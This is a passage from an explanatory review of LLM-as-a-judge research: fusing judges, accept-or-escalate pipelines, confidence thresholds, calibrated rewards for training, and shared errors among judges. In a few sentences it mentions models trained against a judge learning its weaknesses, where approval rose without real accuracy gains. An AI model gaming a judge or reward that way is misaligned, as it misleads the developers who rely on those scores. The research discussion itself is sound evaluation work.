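Tian and colleagues tried to improve both the verdict and the confidence by combining several judges. In their method, LLM-as-a-Fuser, one model reads the question, the two answers, and each judge's verdict, confidence and explanation. It then gives its own verdict and confidence. The table shows some of the results on JudgeBench.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy as fuser | ECE alone | ECE as fuser |
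|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 86.3% | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 84.9% | 16.0 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.7% | 83.1% | 32.7 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 68.6% | 12.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 49.7% | 39.3 | 44.1 |

A plain majority vote among the judges scored 80.0%, with an ECE of 10.8. Only four of the 12 fusers had higher accuracy. Qwen overruled the majority 46 times and was right in 34. GPT-4o overruled it 118 times and was right in six, so it would have done far better by always following the majority.

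Most of the improvement over each model's own score therefore comes from seeing better judges' verdicts. GPT-4.1 mini gained 27 points as a fuser, but it beat the majority vote by only three. Without labelled answers, a developer couldn't have known that Qwen would be a good fuser and DeepSeek-R1 a poor one.

Counting DeepSeek-R1's votes over repeated runs did almost as well as the best fuser, with 85.4% accuracy and an ECE of 7.2. The scoring problem that exaggerates overconfidence in the same study probably affects all these figures, but comparisons between methods should still be fair.

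### Escalation in practice

Li and colleagues tested the accept-or-escalate plan with Jev, the model that returns probabilities but no text, as the first judge and GPT-6 as the second. Jev costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 about $12. The researchers had Jev judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. If the average for the preferred answer reached a set threshold, they kept Jev's verdict. Otherwise GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing Jev's verdict.

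| Test pairs | Threshold | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.90 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers | 0.90 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, five correctness tests | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

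The last two rows are the strongest evidence, because Li and colleagues fixed the whole procedure before running any model on those pairs. The savings are large on easy questions and small on hard ones, as they should be with escalation, since a weak first judge gives few verdicts worth keeping.

The results depend on choosing the threshold well. Li and colleagues ran both judges on about 100 labelled pairs and worked out how much accuracy each threshold would lose compared with GPT-6 alone. In simulations, choosing the cheapest threshold that lost no more than two points on the labelled pairs led to a loss of more than two points on the remaining pairs 40% to 50% of the time.

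Their safer rule allows for the small sample. For each labelled pair, d is 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. With n pairs, an average difference of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the rule accepts a threshold only if

d̄ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

On the PPE sample, a threshold of 0.90 lost exactly two points, so it passed the obvious rule. But the left side of the formula came to −0.043, so the true loss could plausibly be more than four points. The safer rule therefore chose 0.95. In the simulations, the safer rule lost more than two points only about 5% of the time, and less than 1% of the time when each benchmark had its own threshold.

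A sample that mixes benchmarks can hide a failure on one of them. With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, the obvious rule set a threshold of 0.70 from 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. The combined system then scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench.

Escalation also works less well against fluent wrong answers. On pairs from RM-Bench, 1.5% of Jev's verdicts with at least 90% confidence were wrong when the correct answer was more elaborate, compared with 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Style hardly affected GPT-6 on these questions, so it could have corrected many of the errors, but Jev's confidence was too high to trigger escalation. Matching GPT-6's accuracy on pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer would have required a confidence threshold of 0.99, which would have sent 76% of them to GPT-6.

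No threshold helped on the 200 general chatbot responses that judges had to check from their own knowledge, where Jev's AUROC was 0.498.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) also passes doubtful cases from one judge to another. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the method uses labelled examples to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people.

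A guarantee like this has to allow for luck in the labelled sample. Suppose people check 100 verdicts with confidence above a threshold and find two errors. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time would do at least that well in about 12% of such samples, so the check doesn't show with 95% certainty that the error rate is below 5%. Finding no errors in 59 verdicts would be enough to show that. A developer who tries many thresholds needs a stricter test, because one of them might pass by chance.

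The guarantee also depends on new cases being like the labelled ones. If users start asking harder questions, or a developer trains a model to score well with the judge, the old sample is a poor guide to the new error rate. Even when the cases match, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across accepted verdicts. If legal questions were rare, a judge could get a quarter of them wrong and still meet a 5% limit overall.

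The guarantee also covers only agreement with the people who labelled the sample. If lay people labelled it, a threshold could meet its target and still let through advice that a dietitian would reject.

### Rewards that express doubt

Better calibration might also help when a judge's verdicts train another model. A pass/fail judge gives a lucky-looking guess the same reward as a clearly correct solution, whereas one that returns calibrated probabilities could give the guess 0.3 and the solution 0.95.

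Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this with a 26-billion-parameter judge that their company, FuturixAI, had built from a Qwen model. The judge sees a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They asked the question with the options in both orders, averaged the results and adjusted the scale:

log-odds of the reward = a × (log-odds of the judge's probability) + b

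The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). For example, if a is 0.5 and b is 0, a probability of 95% becomes 81%. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept both values fixed during training.

They then trained Qwen3 1.7B on competition mathematics for 100 steps, using the judge's scores as the reward. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached with the answer key as the reward. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so most of the gain came from the judge's scores. On the answers the model wrote during training, the judge's ECE was 7.4 points, compared with 14.1 when they used the token probabilities of the same underlying Qwen model.

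This outcome is much better than in Zhou's experiment, where the judge's approval rose but accuracy didn't. But calibration may not be the reason. The judge was about 15 times the size of the model it trained, so it probably knew far more mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor also predicted that their reward would train a better model than token probabilities, but they report only partial support for the hypothesis that includes this prediction. Training also lasted only 100 steps, which gave the model less time to learn the judge's weaknesses than a longer run would.

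The judge was less well calibrated on hard problems. When training used only 1,758 problems that the model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Training still raised accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with the answer key, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

### When the second judge makes the same mistake

Escalation can correct an error only if the second judge gets the case right. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three inexpensive LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. On 84 of these errors, 12 from each of seven sets of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers, the median of the three ratings also repeated Jev's wrong answer 82 times.

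Using a different first judge or stronger reviewers didn't solve the problem. When the first judge was the Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, the median repeated 73 of its 84 confident errors. When the researchers replaced the three LLM judges with more expensive models from the same companies, 95% of the individual verdicts still repeated Jev's errors.

Some of these disagreements with the human ratings may not be errors. The raters were unanimous on only 10 of the 72 cases with several known ratings. Elsewhere in the study, raters called an answer about LED televisions entirely accurate, while the judges marked it down for saying that the LEDs create the picture. The judges seem to have been right, since the LEDs light an LCD panel from behind.

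The results on health conversations are harder to dismiss. Rao and Callison-Burch picked 12 of Jev's most confident errors on these conversations. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of them. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's verdict in 32 of 36 judgments, when 10 would be expected if their errors were independent.

Shared errors limit how much escalation can help. On the seven sets of ratings, the other judges repeated Jev's errors most often when Jev was most confident, and escalation accepts those verdicts without review. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, starting with Jev and escalating to inexpensive LLM judges never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, though it often saved money. Li and colleagues got better results because GPT-6 was a much stronger second judge and their questions mostly had checkable answers.

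For the same reason, agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose three judges each choose between two answers and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is right 98% of the time.

Now suppose that 10% of the questions fool all three judges, perhaps because the wrong answer repeats a common misconception. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, and their other errors are independent. All three are then right on 63.2% of questions and wrong on 10.1%, so a unanimous verdict is right only 86% of the time. Adding judges that share the misconception won't help, because they will be wrong on those questions too. Training a model against the panel can add to the errors the judges share, as it did in Zhou's experiment.

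### A scale fitted to the wrong questions

A common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 lowers the confidence, and a number below 1 raises it. Li and colleagues fitted this number for Jev on small samples from three tests. The last column shows the corrected confidence for a verdict between two options that started at 90%.

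| Test | Fitted number | A 90% verdict becomes |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.65 | 97% |
| JudgeBench | 2.15 | 74% |
| HaluEval | 4.45 | 62% |

A scale fitted on HaluEval and used on RewardBench would make many reliable verdicts look like guesses. Even on new items from the same test, fitting improved Jev's probabilities only on HaluEval. It made them slightly worse on the other two tests, where the samples had only 64 and 32 pairs. HaluEval's wrong labels may also have inflated the number fitted there, because fitting to them lowers the confidence assigned to verdicts that are actually right.

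VERDI has a similar problem. The version that Qi and colleagues fitted on Indeed's tasks had an AUROC of 0.86 on those tasks but only 0.52 on news summaries. The version fitted on the Wikipedia claims transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.76 on Indeed's tasks. One reason may be that judges write their reasoning differently for different tasks, so word counts and hedges that signal an error in one task mean little in another.

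A fixed threshold can also let through more errors when the questions change. Among Jev's verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 1.8% were wrong on RewardBench and 5.7% on JudgeBench. Jev also escalated far more of the JudgeBench pairs, so a sudden rise in escalations is a useful warning that the questions have become harder. That warning may not appear on factual prose, where Jev's average confidence was 91% but it agreed with the human labels only 54% of the time.
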